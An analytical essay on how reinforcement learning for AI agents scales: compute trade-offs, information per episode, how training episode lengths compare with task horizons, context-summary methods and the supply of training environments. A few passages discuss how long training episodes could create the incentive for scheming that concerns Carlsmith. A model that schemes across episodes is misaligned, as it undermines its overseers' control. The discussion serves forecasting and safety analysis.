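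The cost is falling partly because developers can train smaller models on the long reasoning of stronger ones, as Nvidia and Microsoft did with output from DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The smaller model then reaches similar results more cheaply, so part of the cost of answering each question is replaced by a one-time training expense. Epoch AI warns that models trained this way tend to be more brittle, and that benchmarks may overstate their abilities. These examples also involve smaller models catching up with stronger ones, so they don't show that a leading company can keep moving ahead by training on its own model's reasoning.

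Epoch AI agrees with Ord that when a model can already do a task by thinking longer, doing so is often cheaper than more RL, and that the new abilities RL brings usually come with longer outputs. So Ord is probably right that steady progress requires repeatedly multiplying compute, and that users pay for much of the benefit each time they run the model. But his specific exchange rate is too uncertain to support a forecast to 2030.

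The rate may not be constant. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, RL improved small chess-playing models faster when they had seen more games in pretraining, and a language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. The best share of compute to use for RL also grew with total compute, from 5% to 32% for one of the chess models. If this holds for much larger models, better pretraining will make each unit of RL compute produce more improvement.

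### Results for agents

Recent experiments with agents suggest that what a developer trains on matters more than how many times the model practises. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained models of 4 to 14 billion weights to solve mathematics problems with code, repair software, and use websites and apps. They varied the number of environments, the number of tasks and the number of attempts at each task separately. Their measure of failure is the negative logarithm of the success rate. For each kind of data they fitted

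L = K × D^(−α) + L∞

where L is that measure, D is the amount of data and L∞ is the part that more data cannot remove. A larger α means faster improvement. In the main experiment, α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts. Ten times as many environments therefore removes about 61% of the removable failure. Ten times as many tasks removes 45%, and ten times as many attempts removes 22%.

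Extra compute does not explain the advantage of adding environments, since He and colleagues kept the amount of training almost constant as they added them. Two runs with identical compute ended 14 percentage points apart because their data was divided differently. With few environments, adding tasks hardly helped. The largest gains came from new settings, such as an unfamiliar app or code repository, rather than from new tools in a familiar setting. This is some of the first experimental support for Barnett and colleagues' emphasis on variety, though the models were much smaller than those they had in mind.

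Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple (2026) found a similar pattern in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*. They trained 849 models on artificial apps and found that new tools and new databases became more valuable than new tasks as the budget grew. Their formula predicted the scores of runs with up to 16 times the compute it was fitted on, with an average error of 0.03 on a normalized scale, compared with 0.17 for a formula based only on the number of tasks. They trained the models to imitate a stronger agent because running RL in every setting would have cost too much, so the result supports He and colleagues only indirectly.

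More training of the same kind can quickly stop improving an agent. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, got their best results on a travel-planning test with about 1,000 training samples of mixed difficulty. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) reports that on two tool-use tests, letting an agent take more steps stopped helping beyond a point that depended on the task. Longer episodes are therefore likely to help only when the task requires them.

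### What this implies for budgets to 2030

If RL compute grows fourfold a year from 2026 to 2030, it will increase 256-fold, which by Ord's rule improves performance as much as using 16 times the inference compute. The increase may still be worth its cost. Suppose RL and pretraining cost the same, and call their total T. Another tenfold increase in RL adds 4.5T to the cost of training and gives the same performance as using about 3.2 times as much inference on every answer. It pays for itself if serving the model after the increase costs more than about 2T over its lifetime. The next tenfold increase adds 45T for the same proportional saving, so serving would have to cost more than about 21T. On Ord's numbers, a company with many customers has good reason to make the first increase and much less reason to make the second, unless chips become cheaper or the methods improve.

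The saturating curve gives companies a different reason to stop. With the exponent from the 100,000 GPU-hour run, a model makes 95% of its gain by about 6 times the midpoint compute and 99% by about 15 times. A company that followed the curve would end each run around there and spend the rest of its budget on something that raises the ceiling. He and colleagues' formula for dividing a budget suggests what that might be. For 256 times more compute, it recommends roughly 6.6 times as many environments, 4.5 times as many tasks, twice as many attempts per task and a model 4 times as large. This recommendation extrapolates far beyond their experiments, but it implies that RL compute can keep growing only if the supply of environments grows too.

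If Epoch AI is right that better methods and tasks have raised the returns to RL, the supply of chips, rather than poor returns, will probably limit how fast RL budgets grow. The chess results would even support increasing RL's share of compute over time.

Under any of these interpretations, companies have a reason to use more tokens per episode, even if the tasks stay the same, because much of the benefit of RL comes through longer outputs.

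## Whether long episodes teach too little to be worth their cost

Longer episodes use more compute, but a pass-or-fail reward still gives the training algorithm only one result per attempt. Ord argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that models therefore learn very slowly from RL on long tasks. By his figures, a token of pretraining can teach a model up to about three million times as much as a token of RL on an agent task. This makes month-long episodes expensive, though perhaps feasible by 2028, and developers have already found ways to avoid part of the cost.

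### How much one result can teach

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model passes a task with probability p, a pass conveys −log₂ p bits and a failure −log₂(1 − p), because an unlikely result is more informative than an expected one. The average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a 10% success rate, for example, this is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15 ≈ 0.47 bits. The last column below gives the chance that all eight attempts in a group have the same result, in which case GRPO learns nothing from the task.

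| Success rate | Bits per episode | Groups of eight with identical results |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.8% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 | 43% |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 | 92% |

Training is therefore slow on tasks the model almost always fails. It is equally slow when a developer tries to raise reliability above 99%, a level Ord thinks many practical uses require.

Pretraining provides much more information. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so specifying one takes about 16 bits. A model that knows how common each token is can learn about 11 bits from the next one, and a model that also makes good use of the preceding text can learn about 3. Ord treats 3 bits per token as typical of most of pretraining. As a check, he divides the storage capacity of GPT-4's weights, roughly 3 × 10¹³ bits, by about 10¹³ training tokens and again gets 3. The match is weak evidence, because a model need not fill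 its storage with what it learned.

For RL, Ord starts from DeepSeek-R1, which used about 12,000 tokens on each AIME problem. One result per 10,000 tokens is at most 0.0001 bits per token, or a 30,000th of what pretraining provides. Agents get even less information per token. METR let o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, including input, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about 1.5 hours. Ord guesses that an attempt at such a task produces a million tokens of output, which gives a millionth of a bit per token.

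Over a whole training run, RL provides far less information than pretraining. If R1's two trillion RL tokens came in episodes of 10,000 tokens each, there were 200 million episodes, and their rewards contained at most 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes. At 3 bits per token, the 14.8 trillion tokens of its pretraining contained about 5.5 terabytes. Both figures are upper limits, and Ord cautions that a model may learn much less.

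### What lengthening episodes does to growth

A constant penalty, however large, does not reduce the return on additional compute. If learning each bit takes 30,000 times as much compute in RL as in pretraining, ten times the RL compute still yields ten times as many bits. The return falls only if episodes keep getting longer as training grows. R1's episodes did get longer, with the average answer growing roughly linearly during training from about 500 tokens to about 9,000.

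Suppose the length of an episode, L, rises in step with the number of episodes, E, so that L = c × E. Then

total tokens = E × L = c × E²

A hundred times the compute therefore allows only ten times as many episodes, each ten times as long. If compute grows fourfold a year, it will increase 256-fold by 2030, which is enough for 16 times as many episodes, each 16 times as long. Ord estimates that RL needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference, which is a similar square relationship. Longer episodes might explain part of that pattern, but he derived the estimate from test scores, not from bits of information.

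Ord cites the software engineer Steve Newman, who pointed out that a model training on projects that last a month would learn very slowly, at one bit a month. But a company can run many attempts at once, so the question is what they would cost together. If a million tokens correspond to 1.5 hours of human work, a working month of 167 hours corresponds to about 110 million tokens, or 11,000 times the length assumed for R1. To give a model of R1's size as many month-long episodes as R1 had short ones would take about

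11,000 × 6 × 10²³ ≈ 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The largest training runs would reach this level in early 2028 if they grew fourfold a year from 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025. This calculation relies on Ord's guess about o3 and leaves out the extra compute that attention needs on long texts. A larger model would also need more compute, and nobody knows whether R1's number of episodes would be too few or far more than necessary.

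### Cotra's horizons and an early test

Forecasters used a version of this argument before companies trained language models as agents. In a 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI system capable of transforming the economy. Several of her estimates multiplied three numbers:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per sample × number of samples

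A subjective second is the time in which a model processes as much data as a person does in one second. The middle number, the effective horizon length, is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has improved the model. Cotra considered short horizons of up to 1,000 subjective seconds, medium ones of up to a million (about 12 days) and long ones of up to a billion (about 32 years). Raising the horizon from one second to a million multiplies the compute required by a million. If compute grows fourfold a year, that delays the forecast by ten years.

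The forecast therefore depends heavily on the horizon length, which is hard to estimate, as *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* points out. A forecaster can estimate it by fitting scaling laws to the task or by reasoning about how quickly the task provides feedback. Later events have not settled which horizon was right. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* relays a finding that Cotra underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms). That error would have made her dates too late whatever horizon she used.

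Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, measured the effect of horizon length in a toy experiment at OpenAI. They trained small networks to label handwritten digits, with a reward of 1 for each correct label, and varied how far back the algorithm looked when assigning credit for a reward. With a horizon of 1, it credited only the latest label, but with a horizon of 256 it also credited a long stretch of earlier labels unrelated to the reward, which made each update noisier.

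Their theory predicts that the number of labels a network needs to reach a given accuracy is roughly

samples = a + b × h

where h is the horizon, a reflects the difficulty of the task itself, and b reflects the confusion about credit. At 99% accuracy the measurements followed this line closely, although less so for short horizons and larger networks. Once h is large, doubling it doubles the number of samples. But a longer horizon mostly left unchanged the rate at which compute must grow as networks get larger. In the language of scaling laws, it changed the coefficient and not the exponent, so it acted as a constant penalty.

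This raises the compute requirement less than multiplying everything by the horizon would, because the first term does not grow. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* makes this point but adds that the experiment ignores sparse rewards, which could raise the requirement again. The networks received a reward immediately after each label, and the digits were independent, so the networks never had to explore or deal with the consequences of earlier choices, both of which an agent on a long task must do.

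If a stretch of h labels counts as an episode, the experiment's results match Ord's view on one point, that a long episode teaches the network about as much as a short one. The number of samples needed grew in proportion to h, so the network needed about the same number of episodes at any length.

### Whether a few bits are enough

R1 is a good reason to doubt that the shortage of bits matters much. Its base model became a reasoning model comparable to o1 with at most 25 megabytes of reward information and some fine-tuning on worked examples.

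Part of the explanation is that bits differ in value, as Ord acknowledges. Much of what a model can learn in pretraining, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, is of little use, while knowing whether an attempt succeeded nearly always helps. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) notes that identifying a complex environment completely can take more bits than any limited agent could store. But an agent that faces one of 64 known arcade games needs only 6 bits to identify the game.

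A pretrained model may be like the arcade player. If it can already debug a program in several ways, the rewards only have to select the ones that work. Cheng and colleagues' mathematics results fit this, since RL mostly made their models more reliable at problems they could already solve. Hilton and colleagues trained networks from scratch and estimated that even an infinitely large one would need 100 to 1,000 times as much practice as a person at the video game Dota 2. They expected pretraining to narrow such gaps. This reply is weaker for work that a model cannot yet do at all, which is what forecasts of month-long tasks are about.

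A single result also adjusts many decisions, since it changes the probability of every token in the attempt. But the reward contains no more information, and the update strengthens the useless steps of a successful attempt along with the useful ones. A developer can make better use of the result by working out which tokens mattered. *IAPO* (2026) estimates how much each token contributes to a correct answer, and uses this to train models to reason accurately in fewer tokens.

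Developers can also get more than one bit of information from an attempt. A grader that gives each of ten scores equally often conveys 3.3 bits. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory convey 32, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. Written feedback could contain much more, about 900 bits for a 300-token review at 3 bits per token. However, GRPO uses only numerical rewards, so developers need another method to train on the text.

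A stronger model can give detailed numerical feedback. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-weight agent to answer research questions by searching the web and inspecting images. Early in training, a teacher model calculated its own probability for each token in any attempt that was not fully correct. The update favoured tokens to which the teacher gave a higher probability than the agent did, and it did so more strongly in attempts that earned less reward. The agent therefore received a signal for every token as well as one for the whole attempt.

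Even with this detailed feedback, starting with long episodes did not work well. With the teacher on and a fixed limit of 75 tool-use turns, the agent at first did only about as well as one limited to 25 turns, and then got worse. Tai and colleagues take this as a reason to begin with short episodes. However, the teacher stayed on throughout that run, while their final method uses it only for a brief warm-up, so the long limit may not have been the only cause of the decline.

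### Getting long work from shorter episodes

A company can also train a model on short episodes and use it for long ones. In *Reasoning Cache*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model in stretches of at most 16,000 tokens, then let it work for up to 512,000 tokens. The model reasons about a problem, summarises its reasoning in a paragraph or two, discards the full reasoning and continues from the summary.

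In training, the model went through three such rounds per problem. Wu, Qu and colleagues then chose two of the summaries at random, had the model make eight attempts from each, and rewarded each attempt based on its own answer. They also stored the summaries, so later training could start from a late-round summary without repeating the earlier rounds. The model could therefore practise the twelfth round of a 192,000-token job and get a result after at most 16,000 tokens of new reasoning.

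The results below are for HMMT, a mathematics competition, and FrontierScience, a set of expert-written science problems. The models that worked in rounds had 192,000 tokens for HMMT and 256,000 for FrontierScience.

| Training | Way of working | HMMT | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | one stretch | 39.8% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary RL, 32,000 tokens | one stretch | 48.3% | 21.5% |
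| Original model | rounds | 56.7% | 29.5% |
| Ordinary RL, 32,000 tokens | rounds | 60.2% | 33.5% |
| *Reasoning Cache* | rounds | 66.3% | 34.1% |

On HMMT, working in rounds raised the original model's score by 17 points without any training. Training on summaries added nearly 10 more, while ordinary RL with episodes twice as long added only 3.5. The trained model also solved nearly 35% of the problems that the original had failed to solve in 256 attempts, when given 16 tries of 256,000 tokens each. The original model solved 20% of them working the same way.

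Ord's explanation for the success of RL so far is that it teaches narrow skills very well. He recalls that when DeepMind trained a system on one Atari game, this usually made it harder for the system to learn another, and he predicts that further RL will bring fewer gains in areas that developers did not train on. Wu, Qu and colleagues trained a model only on mathematics, and as Ord would expect, ordinary RL did not raise its science score when it worked in one stretch. But the trained model scored 4 points higher in science than the original when both worked in rounds, so the training had taught it something more general.

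*Reasoning Cache* requires an answer that the developer can check at the end of every round. Mathematics problems provide one, but a half-built program may not. The method matters for arguments about scheming because each reward applies only to the attempt that earned it, so training does not directly reward the model for doing something in one round that helps in a later one. Cursor's training does reward this, because the final reward applies to the whole chain of summaries. A company that used *Reasoning Cache* could therefore sell agents that work for days without giving them the long training incentive that concerns Carlsmith.

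When a task has no intermediate answers, a developer can cut the attempt short and grade the unfinished work. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *KLong* with a 106-billion-parameter agent that reproduces machine-learning papers in code. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours, which they considered infeasible for ordinary RL. They first took thousands of long attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, split them into overlapping pieces that each began with the paper being reproduced, and trained the model to imitate them. Then they ran RL with a time limit, such as two hours, which they raised in stages. When time ran out, another model scored the code against a detailed rubric, so unfinished work could earn partial credit.

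Imitation raised the agent's score on PaperBench, a test of this kind of work, from 38.6 to 55.9, and RL then raised it to 62.6. Nearly three quarters of the gain came from imitation, in which the agent learns from every token. That fits Ord's argument, although RL came second, when the remaining improvements may have been harder to make. Liu, Ma and colleagues also report that the agent's abilities carried over to four other tests, including bug fixing, but imitation may account for much of that transfer too.

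Tai and colleagues also lengthened episodes in stages, up to 75 turns, and their agent kept improving. The entropy formula may explain why. An agent that starts on very long tasks might succeed 1% of the time and get 0.08 bits of information per episode. If it practices on shorter tasks first and its success rate on the long ones rises to 50%, each long episode provides 12 times as much information. But lengthening in stages does not reduce the compute needed for the last stage, because every full-length episode still ends in a single score.

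*Elastic Horizon* adds a stopping rule that sets the limit slightly above the length that covers 90% of recent successful attempts, so the limit can fall as well as rise. In one set of tests, this reduced tokens per training step by up to 25% and gave the highest success rates of the methods compared.

### An experiment that would decide the question

None of these results show how many more episodes a model needs as its tasks get longer. Studies of RL scaling usually fix the length of the task and vary the amount of training, as *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?* observes. A developer could instead train copies of one pretrained model on similar tasks that take about 10,000, 100,000 and a million tokens. If every copy starts at a 50% success rate, each episode initially provides one bit whatever its length. The developer would then count the episodes, E, that each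 copy needs to reach 80%, and fit

E ∝ L^a

where L is the length of an episode. Total compute then grows as L^(1 + a).

If *a* is close to zero, a long episode teaches as much as a short one and the compute needed rises in proportion to episode length, as in Hilton and colleagues' toy task. If *a* is well above zero, long episodes teach less, and month-long training would take much more than the 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP calculated above. If *a* is close to −1, long episodes teach proportionally more, and Ord's limit would have little practical effect.

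The developer should also test how well the copies trained on short episodes perform on the longest tasks. If they match the copies trained on long episodes for the same compute, companies have little reason to train on long episodes, whatever the value of a. Repeating the experiment with partial credit would show how much of the problem comes from the pass-or-fail reward.

The experiment is affordable for a large company. Ten thousand episodes of a million tokens come to ten billion tokens, about as many as Xiaomi used in three RL steps for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Small runs may also be enough to predict larger ones. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind fitted scaling laws to two game environments and accurately predicted the results of runs with up to 100 times as much compute (*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, 2026). Language-model agents may be less predictable.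 The hard part would be making the tasks longer without making them harder in other ways, since a program with a hundred features needs planning that a one-feature program doesn't.

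## How task horizons differ from the length of training episodes

A model with a 16-hour task horizon need not have trained on 16-hour episodes. The horizon is based on how long tasks take humans, and the model may have learned the skills on much shorter tasks. AI companies rarely publish the length of their training episodes, as Ord notes in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, so outsiders can only estimate the difference.

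### Four measures of length

Human working time measures a task, while tokens, tool calls and clock time measure one attempt at it. The number of tokens largely determines how much computing an attempt takes. The number of tool calls shows how often the agent acted and saw a result. Clock time includes waiting, such as for a program to finish, so an attempt can last for hours and contain little text. METR doesn't publish its agents' clock times because they vary greatly with the company running the model and with the scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools.

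None of these measures converts into another at a fixed rate. Estimating the conversion is still useful, because published training limits are mostly given in tokens and forecasts mostly in human hours.

### One task in four units

If a task takes a person 16 hours, an agent that works four times as fast, consistent with METR's "several times", would finish it in four hours.

The number of tokens depends on the agent's speed. Du and colleagues' bug-fixing episodes, at 43,500 to 90,900 tokens in about 15 minutes, imply roughly 50 to 100 tokens a second, including time spent waiting for tools. At 75 tokens a second,

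4 hours × 3,600 seconds × 75 tokens ≈ 1.1 million tokens

For tool calls, Wu and colleagues provide a ratio. The successful travel-planning attempts that they used as demonstrations averaged 10,300 tokens and 9.2 tool calls, or about 1,120 tokens per call. At that rate,

1.1 million tokens ÷ 1,120 ≈ 960 tool calls

So 16 hours of human work corresponds to about four hours of clock time, 1.1 million tokens and 960 tool calls. Each step in this conversion uses a rate taken from a different kind of agent, so the result is only a rough guide. The tool-call figure is especially uncertain, since a coding agent that opens large files uses more tokens per call than an agent that looks up flights.

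Ord guesses that an agent uses a million output tokens to do 1.5 hours of human work, which gives a much higher count of nearly 11 million for 16 hours. At 75 tokens a second, the agent would need about 40 hours, more than twice as long as the person. That is hard to reconcile with METR's observation that agents are faster, so his guess may be several times too high.

If training on month-long tasks uses a tenth of the tokens implied by Ord's rate, it would take about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of the 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP estimated earlier. If the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, they would have reached the lower figure around the middle of 2026, rather than the higher one in early 2028.

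In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI, a model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer working without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. By that estimate, the model was between 6 and 49 times as fast as a person working 40 hours a week.

At 75 tokens a second, 14 hours is about 3.8 million tokens, or 5,600 to 47,000 tokens per hour of human work. Ord's guess implies about 670,000 tokens per hour. Models may be unusually good at rebuilding programs, and Epoch AI names data contamination as an important caveat, since the model may have seen the original code in training. Even so, an episode that covers weeks of human work may contain only a few million tokens.

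The cost per hour of clock time also varies between runs. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), another MirrorCode run lasted 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. It ran more than 30 times as long as the gotree run but cost only about ten times as much, which works out to less than $6 an hour, compared with about $18 for gotree.

### What METR's 16 million tokens mean

According to Ord, METR allowed o3 about 16 million tokens per task. That is about 500 times the length of the longest reasoning chains in DeepSeek-R1's training, which reached 32,000 tokens. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because METR's figure is a limit and includes input as well as output.

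An agent normally rereads its history before each new action. If METR counted that text every time, the total would grow with the square of the number of calls. With 1,120 new tokens per call, the total after n calls is roughly

1,120 × n² ÷ 2

This reaches 16 million after about 170 calls, when the history is only about 190,000 tokens long. On that reading, o3 could work through a history about six times as long as R1's longest chains before it ran out of budget. It might have written more than 190,000 tokens if it discarded its private reasoning between calls.

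Agents also may not benefit from their whole token budget. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then, partly because OpenAI's interface made METR's scaffold use more tokens per action. The model made productive use of the budget, but the gains were modest beyond 5 million tokens. Its horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, only slightly longer than GPT-5's, so a doubled budget doesn't indicate that the horizon has doubled too.

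### Published episode lengths

Most published figures come from smaller developers, and many are limits rather than averages. They can also refer to different stages of training. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) reports that Agents-A1, a model from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, learned to imitate about 100,000 demonstrations, averaging 45,000 tokens each, before any RL. For RL on web-search tasks, the paper gives limits of 131,072 tokens and 300 tool calls but no average.

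Tai and colleagues allowed their research agent up to 128,000 tokens of context and, by the end of training, 75 turns of tool use. Each RL step for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro used 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens across about 25,000 attempts, an average of roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens per attempt.

Less is known about commercial agents. Cursor doesn't give Composer 2's episode length in tokens. The 256,000-token sequences in its report were used for continued pretraining. For RL, Cursor describes long tasks on which the agent might make hundreds of tool calls. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) discusses an internal model trained for long-running tasks and notes that such models can act on their own for hours, days or even weeks. OpenAI doesn't disclose how long the training episodes were.

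| Training | Tokens per episode | Tool use per episode | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 32,000 | none | longest chains |
| Wu and colleagues, travel planning | 30,000 | not stated | limit |
| Du and colleagues, bug fixing | 43,500 rising to 90,900 | not stated | average |
| *Arctic-SWE*, coding | 131,072 | 100 turns | limit |
| Agents-A1, demonstrations | 45,000 | not stated | average, before RL |
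| Agents-A1, search | 131,072 | 300 calls | limit |
| Tai and colleagues, research | 128,000 | 75 turns | limit |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 110,000–150,000 | not stated | average, calculated |
| Composer 2, coding | not disclosed | hundreds of calls on long tasks | description |
| OpenAI's long-running model | not disclosed | not disclosed | none |

An episode of 131,072 tokens is about half an hour of agent work, or two hours of human work, by the conversion above. If Anthropic had trained Claude Mythos Preview only on episodes of that length, its 16-hour horizon would be eight times as long as its training episodes. Leading companies may well use longer episodes than the developers in this table, so the actual ratio could be much smaller.

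### How short training can produce long horizons

Summaries let an agent continue after it has filled its context, the amount of text it can work with at once. In *Reasoning Cache*, they let a model work for far longer than the stretches it was trained on. But the agent has to decide what to keep, and a mistake can make it fail the task. *CompactionRL* (2026) tested this by having different models write summaries for the same agent, and found that the success rate was sensitive to the quality of the summaries.

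Training can make an agent better at summarising its own context. In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush compared summaries from Cursor's trained agent with summaries produced using a carefully written prompt thousands of tokens long. They made the agent summarise whenever its context reached 40,000 tokens in one test and 80,000 in another. The trained summaries halved the error caused by shortening the context and averaged about 1,000 tokens, compared with more than 5,000 for the prompted ones.

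In one trial, an early version of Composer got the video game *Doom* running on a simulated processor. The task took 170 turns, and the model reduced more than 100,000 tokens to a summary of about 1,000. The summary listed what the model had built, which errors it had fixed and what still failed.

Adding summaries to an existing agent doesn't always help. METR tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in a simple scaffold that automatically shortened the context, and the model seemed to do worse than in METR's usual scaffold. But METR had spent far less time refining the simple scaffold and couldn't run both on exactly the same tasks, so the result is weak evidence against summaries in general.

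A model can also combine skills it learned separately. The Shanghai laboratory gave Agents-A1 a competition task, building a system to detect whale calls in recordings. Over 12 hours, the model started from a simple neural network, found that the training and test recordings differed over time, altered the training data and combined several networks. Its best score on a standard measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.58 to 0.9935. The laboratory describes RL on search, instruction following and tool use, but none on machine-learning engineering. The demonstrations for coding and engineering averaged 48,000 tokens.

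That 12-hour run is a selected case, and the model probably spent much of it waiting for networks to train. The demonstrations may also have taken hours, since some came from similar competitions. So although the example shows that a long run is possible without RL on runs of the same kind, it doesn't establish that a model trained on half-hour jobs learned to do 12-hour ones.

Better reliability lengthens the horizon even if the model learns no new skill. Suppose a task fails if any one step fails, and every step has the same chance of success. The chance of getting through 100 steps is then

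at 99% per step: 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

at 99.9% per step: 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

If an agent's error rate falls from 1% of steps to 0.1%, its horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, rises from 69 steps to 693. A developer could achieve this by training on tasks of only 20 or 50 steps. The horizon grows just as much if the agent still errs on 1% of steps but learns to notice and repair nine mistakes out of ten.

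Real tasks don't follow this formula closely. If every step carried the same risk, a model's 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes and a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes, a ratio of 19%. Success falls more gradually with task length than the formula predicts, probably because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. The formula explains why small gains in reliability can lengthen horizons, but it can't predict by how much.

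### When longer episodes are needed

The formula for bits suggests that an agent doesn't need to move to longer tasks to keep learning once it rarely fails short ones. An agent that succeeds on 99.9% of steps passes a 50-step task 95% of the time and gets 0.28 bits from each attempt. It passes a 693-step task half the time and gets one bit from each attempt, but each attempt is 14 times as long. The short task therefore provides about four times as much information per step. If long tasks were only strings of independent steps, a developer would have little reason to train on them.

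In many long tasks, later steps depend on earlier ones. METR's typical multi-hour task involves debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. The Shanghai laboratory observes that the harm from a wrong early tool call may not show until many turns later. Tai and colleagues describe the same problem in research, where an early choice determines which sources the agent trusts and which lines of inquiry remain open. If a training episode ends before the consequences appear, it gives the agent no reason to choose differently.

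OpenAI's experience is the best evidence that a leading company needed some training of this kind. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts. When it trained the long-running model to remember them, the model kept to its instructions for longer, so short tasks had evidently not taught the skill well enough. However, OpenAI might have fixed the problem with episodes much shorter than the runs of days or weeks it has in mind, for example by placing an instruction early in a text and testing whether the model still followed it 200,000 tokens later.

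Agents-A1 provides a second, weaker indication. It won medals in 43.9% of a set of machine-learning competitions, compared with 72.7% for GPT-5.5. The laboratory attributes the gap to the difficulty of keeping a stable goal, remembering past decisions and avoiding repeated trials over many experiments. But Agents-A1 is also much smaller than its strongest rivals, which could explain the gap equally well.

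The skills most likely to need long episodes are remembering a goal, keeping useful notes and making early choices whose benefits come late. A developer could teach much of the rest on shorter tasks. Training the long-range skills also creates the kind of incentive that concerns Carlsmith.

### Where an episode ends

If an agent summarises its work during an episode, the episode's length can't be inferred from the length of the agent's context. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that summarises old tool results whenever its context passes 80,000 tokens, and sometimes discards its history and starts again from what remains. Someone who knew only the 80,000-token threshold could therefore underestimate the length of its episodes.

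*Beyond Turn Limits* (2025) uses another method, a sliding window that replaces older tool results with placeholders and keeps the model's own writing. This lets an agent reach 100 turns within a context of 32,000 tokens. For training, the developers cut each attempt into overlapping sequences and update the model only on the new responses in each sequence. The model therefore trains on short sequences taken from much longer attempts.

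Carlsmith's definition of an episode is a better test because it depends on how far back the reward applies. *ECHO* (2026) divides an agent's attempt into segments whenever the context needs shortening, but the whole attempt is one episode because a single learning signal applies to all of it. Cursor's chains of summaries work the same way. In the *Doom* trial, Composer addressed part of its summary to "the next assistant", as if someone else would take over. In training, the work before and after that summary would have counted as one episode.

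The same test works for a project spread over several sessions. Suppose an agent works on a program on Monday, leaves notes and continues on Tuesday. If the developer grades each day's work separately and applies each grade only to that day's actions, there are two episodes, as in *Reasoning Cache*. If the developer also applies Tuesday's grade to Monday's actions, both days belong to one episode, even if the agent began Tuesday with an empty context.

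Training on live users makes it harder to tell where an episode ends. Cursor trains Composer partly on how people respond to its suggested edits. Most interactions are short, so the response usually arrives within an hour. Cursor expects agents to work in the background for longer, so that users return only every few hours and judge a complete result instead of a single edit. Episodes would then last longer in clock time because users came back later, even if Cursor didn't choose longer training tasks.

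A user's response may also depend on earlier sessions. Someone who lost work on Monday might reject a good edit on Tuesday. If the developer applied that rejection only to Tuesday's edit, the model would get no direct incentive to plan across days. It would get one if the developer rewarded everything the agent did in a month based on, for example, whether the customer was still using the product at the end. The episode would then last a month, even if every conversation took five minutes.

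### What developers could disclose

Average episode length would not be enough to compare training with task horizons, because a few very long episodes could matter more than many short ones. A developer could publish the median, 99th percentile and maximum length of its RL episodes in tokens, tool calls and clock time. It would need to count only new text, so that rereading did not inflate the total, report imitation separately from RL, and state how much of its RL compute went to the longest episodes.

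The developer would also have to explain how far back each reward applies, including across summaries and sessions. This explanation would take a sentence or two and reveal little about the tasks themselves. OpenAI could disclose how long the rollouts were when it trained its long-running model to remember instructions, and how that length compared with the longest runs in use.

Forecasters could compare training tasks directly with task horizons if they had estimates of how long people would take to do those tasks. They could also replace the rates borrowed here with measured ones if METR published the number of new tokens and tool calls in successful attempts at tasks of each length.

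## Whether enough training environments can be built

To train agents on longer tasks, a company needs someone to build the tasks, the software in which the agent works, and a grader that can identify a good result. AI companies can afford these environments, which cost far less than the computing used to train on them. Quality is the harder problem. People in the industry struggle to produce more tasks without introducing faulty graders, and longer tasks are more expensive to check.

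### What a company buys

An environment for office work is often a copy of a familiar application. Barber and Denain's example is an imitation of Airbnb, the holiday-rental site, with realistic listings, prices and filters. The buyer also needs tasks, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates, and a grader that checks the agent's answer. Hundreds of tasks can share one copy. In coding, an environment more often contains a single task, because a stored version of a codebase is fairly cheap to set up.

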